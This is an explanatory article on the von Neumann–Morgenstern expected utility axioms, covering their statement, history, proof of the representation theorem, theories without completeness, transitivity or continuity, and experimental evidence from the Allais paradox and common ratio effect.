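# The von Neumann–Morgenstern expected utility axioms and whether real agents satisfy them

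## What do the four axioms say?

Suppose a person can either take £400 for certain or toss a fair coin that pays £1,000 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss is worth £500 on average, yet many people would take the £400. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk in economics and philosophy, allows either choice. It gives every outcome a number, its utility for the person choosing, and ranks a gamble by its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning £1,000 has a utility of 1, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5. Someone for whom £400 has a utility of 0.6 should therefore take the £400, and someone for whom it has a utility of 0.4 should toss the coin.

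That leaves open where the numbers come from and why anyone should average them. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave an answer in the 1940s with the theorem now named after them. If an agent's preferences between risky options satisfy four conditions, or axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then there is a utility function such that the agent always ranks its options by their expected utility. Conversely, any agent that ranks options this way satisfies all four axioms. Mathematicians call this kind of if-and-only-if result a representation theorem. It concerns only the pattern of an agent's preferences, not the agent's thought process, so a shopper who has never multiplied a utility by a probability can still satisfy every axiom.

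### Lotteries and preferences

An outcome is the final result, described in all the detail the agent cares about, such as £400, a wet walk or a week in Bangkok. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with known probabilities that sum to one. A sure thing is a lottery in which one outcome has probability one. The expression pA + (1 − p)B stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. If A or B is itself a lottery, the expression describes a compound lottery.

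The theory treats a compound lottery as equivalent to the simple lottery found by multiplying the probabilities. For example, a coin toss for a ticket that wins half the time counts as a one-in-four chance of the prize. This leaves out anyone who enjoys the suspense of a two-stage draw. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern identified this as the assumption that comes closest to excluding a pleasure in gambling for its own sake. They kept it because, they argued, economics had no psychology refined enough to do better.

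The notation A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. The agent's preference relation is the set of all such rankings. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B.

### The axioms one by one

Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two lotteries.

*For all A and B: A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).*

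An investor who can rank any two portfolios satisfies the completeness axiom for portfolios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a harder comparison, between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. A donor might think neither result is better than the other and also deny that they are exactly equal. She then has a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

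A gap is easy to mistake for indifference, because in both cases the donor prefers neither option. A small improvement to one option can distinguish them. Let A be the reading lessons, B the longer lives, and A+ the reading lessons plus a free dictionary, so that A+ ≻ A. If the donor is indifferent between A and B, she must prefer A+ to B, since anything better than A is also better than anything exactly as good as A. If she has a gap, she may still have no ranking between A+ and B, even though she prefers A+ to A.

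Transitivity links the comparisons together.

*If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.*

A tenant who ranks flats by rent alone will never violate transitivity, but a car buyer who compares cars on several features might. Suppose she prefers the second car to the first for its speed, the third to the second for its safety, and the first to the third for its looks. Her preferences then form a cycle. Some philosophers see nothing wrong with this, since a different feature is salient in each comparison. John Broome replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the desirability of a fully described car cannot depend on which car it is compared with. If the comparison does change what the buyer gets, the description of the car should include that change, and the cycle disappears. A more practical objection to cyclic preferences is the money pump, in which a trader trades her from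 car to car round the cycle and charges a fee on the way.

The continuity axiom concerns trade-offs between chances and stakes.

*If A ≻ B ≻ C, there is a probability p such that pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.*

Under continuity, if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B, however good A is and however bad C is. Many people baulk at this when C is death, and would say that no odds could persuade them to risk their lives for ten dollars. But the encyclopedia notes that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, despite the minuscule chance of being killed, so their behaviour satisfies continuity whatever they say. Someone who ranked every option by her chance of survival, and used money only to break ties, would stay on the kerb. She would violate continuity because she would consider any mixture with some chance of death worse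 than staying put, and a mixture with none better. Moral rules that forbid killing an innocent person whatever else is at stake have the same structure, and face the same problem once every act carries some tiny risk of killing.

Independence is the axiom that does most of the work and has drawn most of the fire.

*For every C and every p above 0 and below 1: A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.*

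Under the independence axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose a diner prefers soup to salad, then learns that the kitchen may close before her order goes in, in which case she will get bread whatever she ordered. If she still orders the soup, her choice satisfies independence. The chance of bread is the same for both orders, so it gives her no reason to switch.

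Only one outcome of a lottery occurs, so the diner gets soup or bread but never both. This is the standard answer to the objection that the value of soup could depend on what accompanies it, as a left shoe is worth more with a right shoe. The economist Paul Samuelson at first hesitated over the axiom, but wrote that "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'" had won him over.

Not everyone accepts the independence axiom. A parent with one concert ticket and two children might be indifferent between giving it to Ann (A) and giving it to Ben (B), but prefer tossing a coin to either because a toss is fair. An equal mixture of A and B is the coin toss, and an equal mixture of B with itself is B. Since A ~ B, independence requires indifference between the toss and B, but the parent strictly prefers the toss. She values how the ticket is allocated, which is not part of either outcome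 on its own. The most famous violations, the Allais paradox and its relatives, instead involve money and the appeal of a certain outcome.

### How the theorem came about

The idea of averaging utilities is two centuries older than the axioms. It comes from a puzzle about the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2 ducats if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one ducat to the average prize (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the average is infinite, but no sensible person would pay a fortune to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people average the utility of their wealth, and that utility grows only as the logarithm of wealth. A player who owns nothing else should then value the game at 4 ducats.

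Bernoulli assumed that people value a gamble by the probability-weighted average of its utilities. Two centuries later, von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this rule from axioms and left the shape of the utility function open. They wanted numerical payoffs for their theory of games at a time when most economists accepted only rankings, and they saw that choices between gambles contain more information than a ranking. In their example, a drinker who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk must choose between a cup of coffee and a glass that a fair chance device will fill with tea or milk. If she takes the coffee, the step up from milk to coffee is larger for her than the step from coffee to tea. They stated axioms that make this comparison exact in the 1944 edition of their book, promising a proof elsewhere, and published the proof in an appendix to the second edition in 1947.

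Readers who looked for independence among those axioms did not find it because the notation already assumed it, according to Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995). Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to "utilities", which at that stage are classes of equally good lotteries rather than numbers, and their book allows one class to be mixed with another. A mixture of "everything exactly as good as coffee" with "everything exactly as good as milk" has a definite place in the ranking only if it makes no difference which member of each class goes into the mixture. So if P ~ P′, then pP + (1 − p)Q must be exactly as good as pP′ + (1 − p)Q, which is independence stated for indifference.

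The mathematics was sound, but nobody could examine the independence assumption because nobody had written it down. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage claimed that a weaker assumption would suffice, and Savage changed his mind only after corresponding with Samuelson in 1950. Jacob Marschak and John Nash both published the independence assumption that year, in the same issue of *Econometrica*, and neither claimed it as new. Norman Dalkey had already worked out where the theory implicitly assumed independence in a 1949 paper that few people noticed, and Edmond Malinvaud's 1952 note was the first published explanation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had defended their mixing of utilities by analogy with physics, where one can add masses. Fishburn and Wakker find the analogy weak here, because physicists know from measurement that swapping an object for another of equal mass never changes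 the total, while the corresponding claim about lotteries has no such evidence.

### Description, standard or convention

The same four sentences can serve three purposes, and evidence that is fatal to one may be irrelevant to another.

Used as a description, the axioms are a hypothesis about how people, animals or machines choose, and a well-run experiment can refute it. According to Fishburn and Wakker, theorists developed most of the rivals to expected utility to describe behaviour, because the independence axiom had so often failed to predict it.

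As a standard of rationality, the axioms concern how an agent ought to choose. A survey showing that most people break independence does not refute that standard, just as a survey of arithmetic mistakes does not refute arithmetic. An argument that a person can have good reason to break independence would count against it, and the example of the parent with the concert ticket supports such an argument. The decision analysis methods that consultants and physicians use to weigh risky options rest on expected utility, so they lose their justification if independence is unjustified.

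The axioms can also be a modelling convention. The analyst then assumes that the agent satisfies them and describes the outcomes in whatever way makes this true. For example, she can split the parent's outcome "Ben gets the ticket" into "Ben gets it after a fair toss" and "Ben gets it because his mother picked him", so that the parent no longer breaks independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theorists embrace this approach and treat expected utility as an organising principle for describing an agent's beliefs and desires. But if the analyst may redescribe outcomes after seeing the choices, no behaviour can break an axiom, and "this agent maximises expected utility" doesn't help predict what the agent will do next. Anyone who wants to test the axioms therefore has to decide beforehand which outcomes count as the same.

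Von Neumann and Morgenstern partly mixed these purposes. They were looking for principles that define "rational behavior", yet they called it "a question of fact" whether individuals and organisations can compare every pair of options. They granted that it might be more realistic to allow for pairs that a person cannot compare, and said that the matter deserved further study. They noted that a theory without completeness was possible, with utility as a list of several numbers instead of one, but they found that version less satisfactory and did not develop it.

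### Reading preferences off choices

Nobody can observe a preference directly, so the usual procedure is to offer an agent A and B and, if it takes A, record A ≽ B. Economists of the revealed-preference school hold that a preference is just the disposition to choose. Completeness is then almost guaranteed, since an agent that must pick will pick something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. If they are right, a donor who must choose between funding reading lessons and extending lives may pick one without preferring it.

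A single choice can't violate the axioms. If two lotteries A and B differ, at least one outcome must be more likely under A than under B, because the probabilities in each sum to one. If that outcome has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0, A has the higher expected utility. An agent that picks A has therefore chosen as some expected utility maximiser would, and every expected utility maximiser satisfies the axioms. Even a man who takes £5 when he could have had £10 doesn't violate them by that choice alone, though he may be foolish or dislike money.

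Violations of the axioms show up only across several choices, and even then the choices may have another explanation. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A seems to violate transitivity, but she may be indifferent between all three and picking at random. An experimenter has to show that her preferences are strict, for example by finding that she gives up a little money for each swap, or that the cycle recurs more regularly than chance would produce.

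A preferential gap can also make choices ambiguous. Suppose the donor picks A over B on Monday and B over A+ on Tuesday, while always preferring A+ to A. These choices violate transitivity if each one reveals a ranking, but an observer who allows for gaps will see a violation of completeness instead. The choices alone don't show which reading is right. Continuity is the hardest of the four axioms to test, because violating it means rejecting every possible mixture, and an experimenter can offer only a finite number. For example, the walker who refuses a one-in-a-million risk of death might accept a risk of one in a billion.

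### Known and unknown probabilities

The theorem takes the probabilities as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted them as long-run frequencies, like those at a roulette table, because they wanted a firm numerical basis for utility. Economists call choice with known probabilities "choice under risk". They contrast it with "choice under uncertainty", where the agent has to judge the probabilities itself, like a mountaineer deciding whether the weather will hold.

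Savage closed that gap in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He replaced lotteries with acts whose results depend on the state of the world. He then proved that an agent whose preferences among acts satisfy his longer list of axioms behaves as if it had a utility function and a single set of probabilities.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn problem tests that further step. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. For this preference to fit Savage's theory, they would have to think that red and black are each less than 50 per cent likely in the second urn, which is impossible when every ball is one or the other.

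## How do the axioms produce a utility function?

When the list of possible outcomes is finite, the proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also gives a method for measuring utility. It matches each outcome with a chance of getting the best outcome on the list instead of the worst, and uses that chance as the outcome's utility. The proof below follows the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk*, using the example of a woman who chooses between gambles on $0, $50 and $100.

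### From preferences to numbers

The proof starts by putting the outcomes in order. By completeness she can compare any two of them, and by transitivity the comparisons never run in a circle, so a finite list must have a best outcome and a worst one. Here they are $100 and $0. (An agent who is indifferent between the best and the worst is indifferent between all lotteries, and a function that gives every outcome the same utility describes her.)

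Let T(p) be a ticket that pays $100 with probability p and $0 otherwise. Independence implies that an agent who prefers $100 to $0 always prefers the ticket with the better chance of paying $100. Take T(0.8) and T(0.6). Mixing $100 and $0 each with the same 20 per cent chance of $0 preserves her ranking, so she prefers T(0.8) to $0. Now mix a one-quarter chance of each of these with a three-quarters chance of T(0.8). The first mixture is still T(0.8). The second pays $100 with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so it is T(0.6). By independence, she prefers T(0.8) to T(0.6). The same argument works for any two tickets.

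Continuity then guarantees that some ticket is exactly as good to her as $50. There is only one such ticket, because she always prefers a better chance of winning. The proof defines the utility of $50 as that ticket's chance of winning. An interviewer could find the number by offering her a choice between $50 and T(0.5), then T(0.9), then T(0.7), and so on until she no longer cares which she gets. If this happens at T(0.8), the utility of $50 is 0.8. T(1) is $100 for certain and T(0) is $0 for certain, so those outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0.

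The remaining case is a lottery that can pay any of the three amounts. Suppose L has a half chance of $50, a quarter chance of $100 and a quarter chance of $0. She finds $50 exactly as good as T(0.8), so by independence she is indifferent between L and a version of L that gives her T(0.8) instead of $50. This version pays only $100 or $0, and the probability of $100 is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 = 0.65, so L is exactly as good as T(0.65). If a lottery has more outcomes, we can replace them with their tickets one at a time, and by transitivity she is indifferent between the original lottery and the final version.

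The calculation that produced 0.65 multiplied each outcome's probability by its utility and added the results, which is the definition of expected utility. For a lottery that yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the matching ticket's chance of winning is:

*p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)*

Every lottery has a matching ticket, and she ranks tickets by their chance of winning. Transitivity requires her to rank the lotteries in the same order, so she ranks them by expected utility. For example, she prefers a sure $50 (0.8) to L (0.65), and L to an even chance of $100 (0.5), although all three pay $50 on average.

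Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of these steps, most often the swap inside L. The agent may like a sure $50 partly because it is sure. Inside L she gets the $50 only half the time, so it loses that appeal and she might now prefer T(0.8) in its place, which independence rules out.

### The converse

The proof in the other direction is shorter. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, whatever her utility function. Her preferences are complete because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and they are transitive because the order of numbers is transitive.

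Ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies independence. The expected utility of pA + (1 − p)C is p times that of A plus (1 − p) times that of C. The expected utility of pB + (1 − p)C has the same second term, so the mixture with A ranks at least as high as the mixture with B exactly when A ranks at least as high as B. The ranking also satisfies continuity. For example, if A, B and C have expected utilities of 10, 7 and 2, a mixture of A and C that gives A a probability of (7 − 2)/(10 − 2), or five-eighths, has an expected utility of 7, the same as B.

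Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, wrote out both directions in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Theorists usually write the independence axiom with the shared lottery second in each mixture. For the formal proof, Parsert and Kaliszyk also had to show that an agent's indifference is preserved when the shared lottery comes first, a result they had not seen stated anywhere.

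An infinite list of outcomes, such as every possible sum of money, may have no best or worst member to fix the scale, and the theorem then needs a stronger form of continuity. Hara, Ok and Riella give a version for infinite lists in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (2015) and trace it to a 1972 paper by Grandmont. The utility function it produces has an upper and a lower limit, so it cannot be Bernoulli's logarithm of wealth, which grows for ever.

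### What the numbers mean

The choice of 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 50 and add 20, then $0, $50 and $100 have utilities of 20, 60 and 70. Since a lottery's probabilities sum to one, its expected utility changes in the same way. L's expected utility goes from 0.65 to 52.5, and the ranking of lotteries doesn't change. Replacing u with au + b, where a is above zero, is called a positive affine transformation. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is another example, which changes both the size of a degree and the zero point.

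No other kind of change preserves her preferences. Suppose a second function v also describes them. She is indifferent between $50 and T(0.8), so v must give the two the same expected utility, and v($50) must equal 0.8 × v($100) + 0.2 × v($0). The same holds for any outcome x:

*v(x) = v(worst) + [v(best) − v(worst)] × u(x)*

Once we pick v's values for the best and worst outcomes, all its other values follow, and v is a positive affine transformation of u.

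Taking square roots, for instance, keeps the three sums of money in the same order but represents different preferences. The utility of $50 rises from 0.8 to about 0.89, so someone with the new utilities would take the $50 over T(0.85), while the woman in the example would take the ticket. Without risk, u and its square root are interchangeable because only the order of the outcomes matters, as MIT OpenCourseWare points out.

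Ratios between differences in utility stay the same under any change of unit and zero. The step from $0 to $50 is four times the step from $50 to $100, whether the steps are 0.8 and 0.2 or 40 and 10. Ratios between the utilities themselves do change. The utility of $100 is 1.25 times that of $50 on the first scale and about 1.17 times on the second, so it makes no sense to ask how many times better $100 is than $50. The theorem also gives no meaning to the claim that $50 is worth more to the woman than to her brother, or to the sum of their utilities, because each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit and zero.

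On a graph of her utility against money, the line rises steeply to $50 and then flattens. This shape is called concave, and it means she is risk averse: she tends to prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payout. If $50 had a utility of 0.5, the line would be straight and she would care only about the average payout. If it had a utility of 0.3, the line would bend upward and she would choose the even chance of $100 over the sure $50.

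The 0.8 reflects both how much the woman values the money and how she feels about risk, and we cannot separate the two by observing her choices between gambles. The first $50 may give her four times as much satisfaction as the second. But a different woman who enjoys every dollar equally and hates uncertainty could also be indifferent between $50 and T(0.8), and the proof would give her the same utilities. To read the 0.8 as a measure of satisfaction, we must also assume that she averages her satisfaction when she gambles, and none of the axioms implies that. Similarly, when the drinker prefers a sure coffee to an even chance of tea or milk, the step from milk to coffee is "larger" for her in the sense that it counts for more in her gambles.

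Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". The 0.8 is therefore only a record of the woman's indifference between $50 and T(0.8), and can't explain it. It becomes informative when we use it to predict her other choices, such as her preference for L over an even chance of $100.

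### The probability triangle

With only three outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle. The horizontal axis shows the probability of $50, and the vertical axis shows the probability of $100. The remaining probability goes to $0. A certain $0 is the bottom-left corner, a certain $50 the bottom-right corner and a certain $100 the top corner. The tickets T(p) run up the left side. A mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between them, closer to the one with the larger share.

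An indifference curve joins lotteries that the agent finds equally good. Independence makes these curves straight. If the agent is indifferent between P and Q, she remains indifferent when each is mixed with Q in the same proportion. Mixing Q with itself gives Q, so every mixture of P and Q is as good as Q. These mixtures form the straight line from P to Q, so the whole line lies on one indifference curve.

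Independence also makes the lines parallel. Mixing P and Q half and half with a certain $0 moves both points halfway towards the bottom-left corner. The line between them becomes half as long but keeps its direction, and by independence she is still indifferent between its two ends. In the example, one indifference line runs from a certain $50 to T(0.8), and another from a half chance of $50 to T(0.4). Both have a slope of −0.8, and 0.8 is the utility of $50.

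For someone who cares only about the average payout, the lines would drop by 0.5. The more risk-averse the agent, the steeper the lines, up to a limit of 1. The slope determines her preferences among all lotteries in the triangle, so an experimenter who finds two different lotteries there that she considers equally good can predict her choice between any other two. Independence is therefore a demanding hypothesis, and it is easy to test because the experimenter can measure the slope in one part of the triangle and check whether it is the same in another.

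### Removing one axiom at a time

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not develop a theory without the completeness axiom. The mathematician Robert Aumann published the first systematic treatment of such a theory in 1962. He thought all the axioms were implausible as descriptions of people, but he found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas quote his remark in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) and think the importance of allowing for incomplete preferences is now beyond dispute.

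Suppose the woman is unsure what $50 is worth to her, and any utility from 0.6 to 0.8 seems reasonable. We can describe her with a set of utility functions, one for each value in that range. She ranks A at least as high as B only if every function gives A at least as much expected utility as B. Every function puts $50 above T(0.5) and below T(0.9). Some put $50 above T(0.7) and others put it below, so she has a preferential gap between the two. The gap remains if the ticket is improved to T(0.71), just as adding a free dictionary to the reading lessons need not settle the donor's choice.

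Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that preferences which satisfy the remaining axioms always have such a set of utility functions when the list of outcomes is finite, and in many infinite cases too. The continuity axiom has to be reworded, however. This woman violates the usual version as well as completeness, because everything between T(0.6) and T(0.8) falls in the gap and so no ticket is exactly as good to her as $50. Under Aumann's version, which does not depend on an exact match, if every mixture of A and B is better than C, however small the share of A, then B must be at least as good as C. This condition is enough to guarantee a set of utility functions when there are finitely many outcomes, but McCarthy and colleagues found that it can be too weak when there are infinitely many.

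Transitivity received much less attention, and Hara and colleagues were the first to work out what happens when an agent may violate it but satisfies the other three axioms. They treat each utility function as one of the agent's "selves" and arrange the selves in groups so that any two groups share a member. The agent ranks A at least as high as B if every group contains at least one self that ranks them that way.

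A car buyer who judges by speed, safety and looks, and goes with any two of these that agree, fits the pattern. Her groups are the three possible pairs. Suppose her rankings, from best to worst, are these:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Third car | Second car | First car |
| Safety | Second car | First car | Third car |
| Looks | First car | Third car | Second car |

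Two of the three criteria favour the second car over the first, two favour the third over the second, and two favour the first over the third. Each criterion is consistent, but the buyer's preferences form a cycle. Hara and colleagues also proved that independence alone guarantees a representation of this general type, though without completeness the groups need not overlap. They therefore treat independence as the assumption that distinguishes expected utility from other theories.

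Someone who prefers a penny to nothing, but would never accept any risk of death to get it, violates continuity, so we can't give her a utility function. Suppose death has a utility of 0 and the penny has a utility of 1. She refuses the penny if it comes with a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, so getting nothing must have a utility above 0.999. She also refuses it at a one-in-a-million risk, so that utility must be above 0.999999. Since she refuses it at every risk, however small, the utility of getting nothing must be at least 1. But she prefers the penny to nothing, so it must also be less than 1.

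An agent who refuses any risk of death for a penny can be represented with two numbers per outcome, though not with one. Death gets the pair (0, 0), nothing gets (1, 0) and the penny gets (1, 1). The agent averages the first and second numbers of a lottery separately, ranks lotteries by the first average, and uses the second only to break ties. A penny with a one-in-a-million risk of death has a first average of 0.999999, which is lower than the 1 for getting nothing. This kind of ranking is called lexicographic because a dictionary also uses the second letters of words only when the first letters match. Hausner and Wendel proved in 1952 that an agent who satisfies every axiom except continuity always has a lexicographic ranking, although it may need more than two numbers. The ranking still satisfies independence because each average is an expected value.

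An agent who satisfies every axiom except independence still ranks all lotteries from best to worst. If tiny changes in probability never make that ranking jump, a function V can assign every lottery a number that reflects its place. But V need not be an average of the utilities of the outcomes. For example, a parent might be indifferent between giving a concert ticket to Ann and giving it to Ben, but prefer to toss a coin. If p is Ann's chance of getting the ticket, the function V = p(1 − p) fits the parent's preferences. It is 0 when either child is certain to get the ticket and highest, at 0.25, for a fair toss. No average of utilities for "Ann gets it" and "Ben gets it" could fit these preferences, because an average of two numbers is never higher than both.

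The size of a difference in V is also meaningless, because the square root of V ranks the parent's lotteries exactly as V does. In the triangle, the indifference curves can now bend, and their slope can vary from place to place. Each rival theory of choice has a particular formula for V.

### Why a finite set of choices cannot refute continuity

Hara and colleagues call continuity "empirically untestable", and Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that conditions like it have no content for a finite collection of options. The woman who won't risk death for a penny shows why. Suppose an experimenter offers her a penny to accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, then one in a million, then one in a billion, and she refuses every time. An expected utility maximiser would do the same if the penny had a utility of 1, getting nothing a utility of 0 and death a utility of minus one trillion.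 Even at one in a billion, the risk lowers the gamble's expected utility by 1,000, while the penny adds less than 1. This maximiser would accept a risk of one in ten trillion, so that offer could tell the two agents apart. But if the woman refused it too, her choices would still fit a maximiser who gave death an even lower utility.

The same trick works for any agent with two-number utilities and any finite list of lotteries. It adds a small multiple of each outcome's second number to its first. Because the list is finite, there is a smallest gap between unequal first averages and a largest gap between second averages. A small enough multiple will therefore never reverse a difference in the first average, but it will still break ties. This gives an ordinary utility function that ranks every lottery on the list as the lexicographic agent does. Reported tests of continuity, including some on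 monkeys, therefore check something narrower than the axiom itself, such as whether the animal switches from a safe reward to a gamble as the odds improve.

When an agent violates independence, two choices can be enough to refute expected utility. In the parent's case, it is enough to strictly prefer the toss both to giving Ann the ticket and to giving it to Ben.

An experimenter can test any finite set of choices between lotteries against expected utility. Each choice becomes an inequality between expected utilities, and a computer can work out whether any set of utilities satisfies all the inequalities. If one does, no further analysis of the same choices can show that the agent violated expected utility. Andrews recommends tests with this property for AI systems and takes his examples from economists' work on revealed preference. One of them, Afriat's theorem, gives a condition on a finite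 list of purchases at varying prices that holds exactly when some utility function could explain them all. Passing such a test does not identify the utility function, since many functions may fit the same choices.

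## Do people obey the independence axiom?

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais challenged expected utility theory with two problems about large sums of money. The more famous one, usually quoted with prizes of 1 million and 5 million francs, has two choices. The first is between 1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of 1 million and a 10 per cent chance of 5 million. Here many of the same people choose the chance of 5 million, which offers five times the money at almost the same odds.

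### Two choices that no utility function allows

Someone who prefers the certain million to the gamble must have utilities such that:

*u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.89u(1m) + 0.01u(0)*

Subtracting 0.89u(1m) from both sides leaves:

*0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0)*

To prefer the 10 per cent chance of 5 million in the second choice, she needs:

*0.10u(5m) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1m) + 0.89u(0)*

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives the opposite of what she needed before:

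*0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1m)*

Savage and many later experimenters presented the problem as a table, which makes the role of independence easier to see. In this version, one of 100 numbered tickets decides the prize.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| First choice, risky | 1 million | 5 million | 0 |
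| Second choice, safer | 0 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Second choice, riskier | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

Within each choice, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever option she picks, so under independence they can't affect her decision. On the other eleven tickets, both choices offer the same two options, a certain 1 million or a ten-in-eleven chance of 5 million. The choices differ only in what tickets 1 to 89 pay, which is 1 million in the first and nothing in the second. When changing this shared payoff reverses someone's choice, economists call the reversal a common consequence effect.

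In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave a similar problem to 72 people. In the first choice 59 of them took the certain sum, and in the second only 12 took the safer option. At most 12 people can have chosen the safer option both times, and at most 13 can have chosen the riskier one both times, so at least 47 switched. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) point out in *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty* that no more than 35 per cent can therefore have obeyed expected utility.

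Allais's other problem has two choices, the second of which divides the chances of winning in the first by 100. The first choice is between 100 million francs for certain and a 98 per cent chance of 500 million. The second is between a 1 per cent chance of 100 million and a 0.98 per cent chance of 500 million. Kahneman and Tversky's version, usually quoted in dollars, has smaller prizes and divides the chances by four. They found that 80 per cent of people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, while 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000.

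If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first majority choice requires u($3,000) > 0.8u($4,000). The second requires 0.2u($4,000) > 0.25u($3,000), and multiplying both sides by four turns this into 0.8u($4,000) > u($3,000). The two conditions again contradict each other. This reversal is called the common ratio effect because the experimenter creates the second choice by multiplying both winning probabilities in the first by the same ratio, one quarter.

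Together, the two problems test whether a person's indifference lines in the probability triangle are parallel. The line from the certain $3,000 to the 80 per cent chance of $4,000 has a slope of −0.8, and so does the line between the two scaled-down options. Someone who makes both majority choices has indifference lines steeper than this near the certain $3,000 and flatter near the corner for winning nothing. She is more averse to risk when one option is certain than when she will probably win nothing either way.

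### Where the effects appear and where they don't

Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko collected the later experiments on each problem and reanalysed their data. They covered the common consequence effect in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022) and the common ratio effect in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2022). For each experiment, they compared the number of people who switched from safe to risky with the number who switched the other way.

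| Result | Common consequence | Common ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 81 | 143 |
| Pairs of choices | 8,947 | 14,909 |
| Allais's effect | 38 (46.9%) | 85 (59.4%) |
| No effect | 27 (33.3%) | 43 (30.1%) |
| Reverse effect | 16 (19.8%) | 15 (10.5%) |

The results depend heavily on the numbers the experimenter picks. For the common ratio effect, the ratio matters most. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that cutting it from one quarter, the median in their data, to Allais's one hundredth would raise the proportion of people who switch from safe to risky by about 13 percentage points. Both effects are also more common when the middle prize is close to the top prize. In an earlier experiment, Blavatskyy reversed the common ratio effect by moving these two prizes further apart.

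In Allais's common consequence problem, the risky option replaces eleven tickets worth a million each with ten that win 5 million and one that wins nothing. Blavatskyy and colleagues found that the Allais effect tends to reverse when the risky option instead splits the probability equally between the top prize and nothing. People then tend to take the risk when the alternative is a certain prize and play safe when it isn't.

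The common ratio pattern also depends on how the experimenter describes the options. Kahneman and Tversky's second choice could be described as a compound lottery, with a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second stage that offers either $3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. The final probabilities are the same, but the pattern is about 21 percentage points more frequent when people see a plain list of probabilities than when they see the compound version. Most of the difference comes from people who gamble both times when they see the compound version.

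It is harder to tell whether real money matters, because the studies with high payoffs all used imaginary money. The median top prize was $123 in hypothetical experiments and $34 in real ones. The common ratio pattern becomes more frequent as imaginary prizes rise, but seems to become less frequent as real prizes rise. Blavatskyy and colleagues' estimates imply that the pattern is more common with real stakes than with imaginary ones when the top prize is below roughly $40, and less common above that. But the decline as real prizes rise is no longer statistically significant once they allow for similarities between experiments in the same country.

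At very small stakes, playing for real money seems to matter less than how the options are displayed. Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues gave 96 people the Allais problem with a middle prize of $8 and a top prize of $10. Each person chose six times, with the shared outcome on the 89 tickets ranging from nothing to $20. When the options appeared in a table, 56 per cent of those playing for real money satisfied expected utility in all six choices, as did 60 per cent of those who weren't. When the options were described in prose, only 38 per cent of those playing for real money did. The groups had about 30 people each, so these differences are rough, but all three rates are far above the 3 per cent expected from random choice.

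The same experiment casts doubt on the usual idea that certainty has a special appeal. If it did, people should have played safe when the shared outcome was $8, which makes the safe option certain, and gambled at the other five values, but nobody did. The most common violation, made by 14 per cent of participants, was to gamble when the shared outcome was nothing and play safe at every other value. When the shared outcome is nothing, both options carry a large chance of winning nothing, so playing safe does not remove that risk. Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues conclude that people dislike the prospect of winning nothing, and further tests with $1 in place of zero suggested that the effect depends on zero itself.

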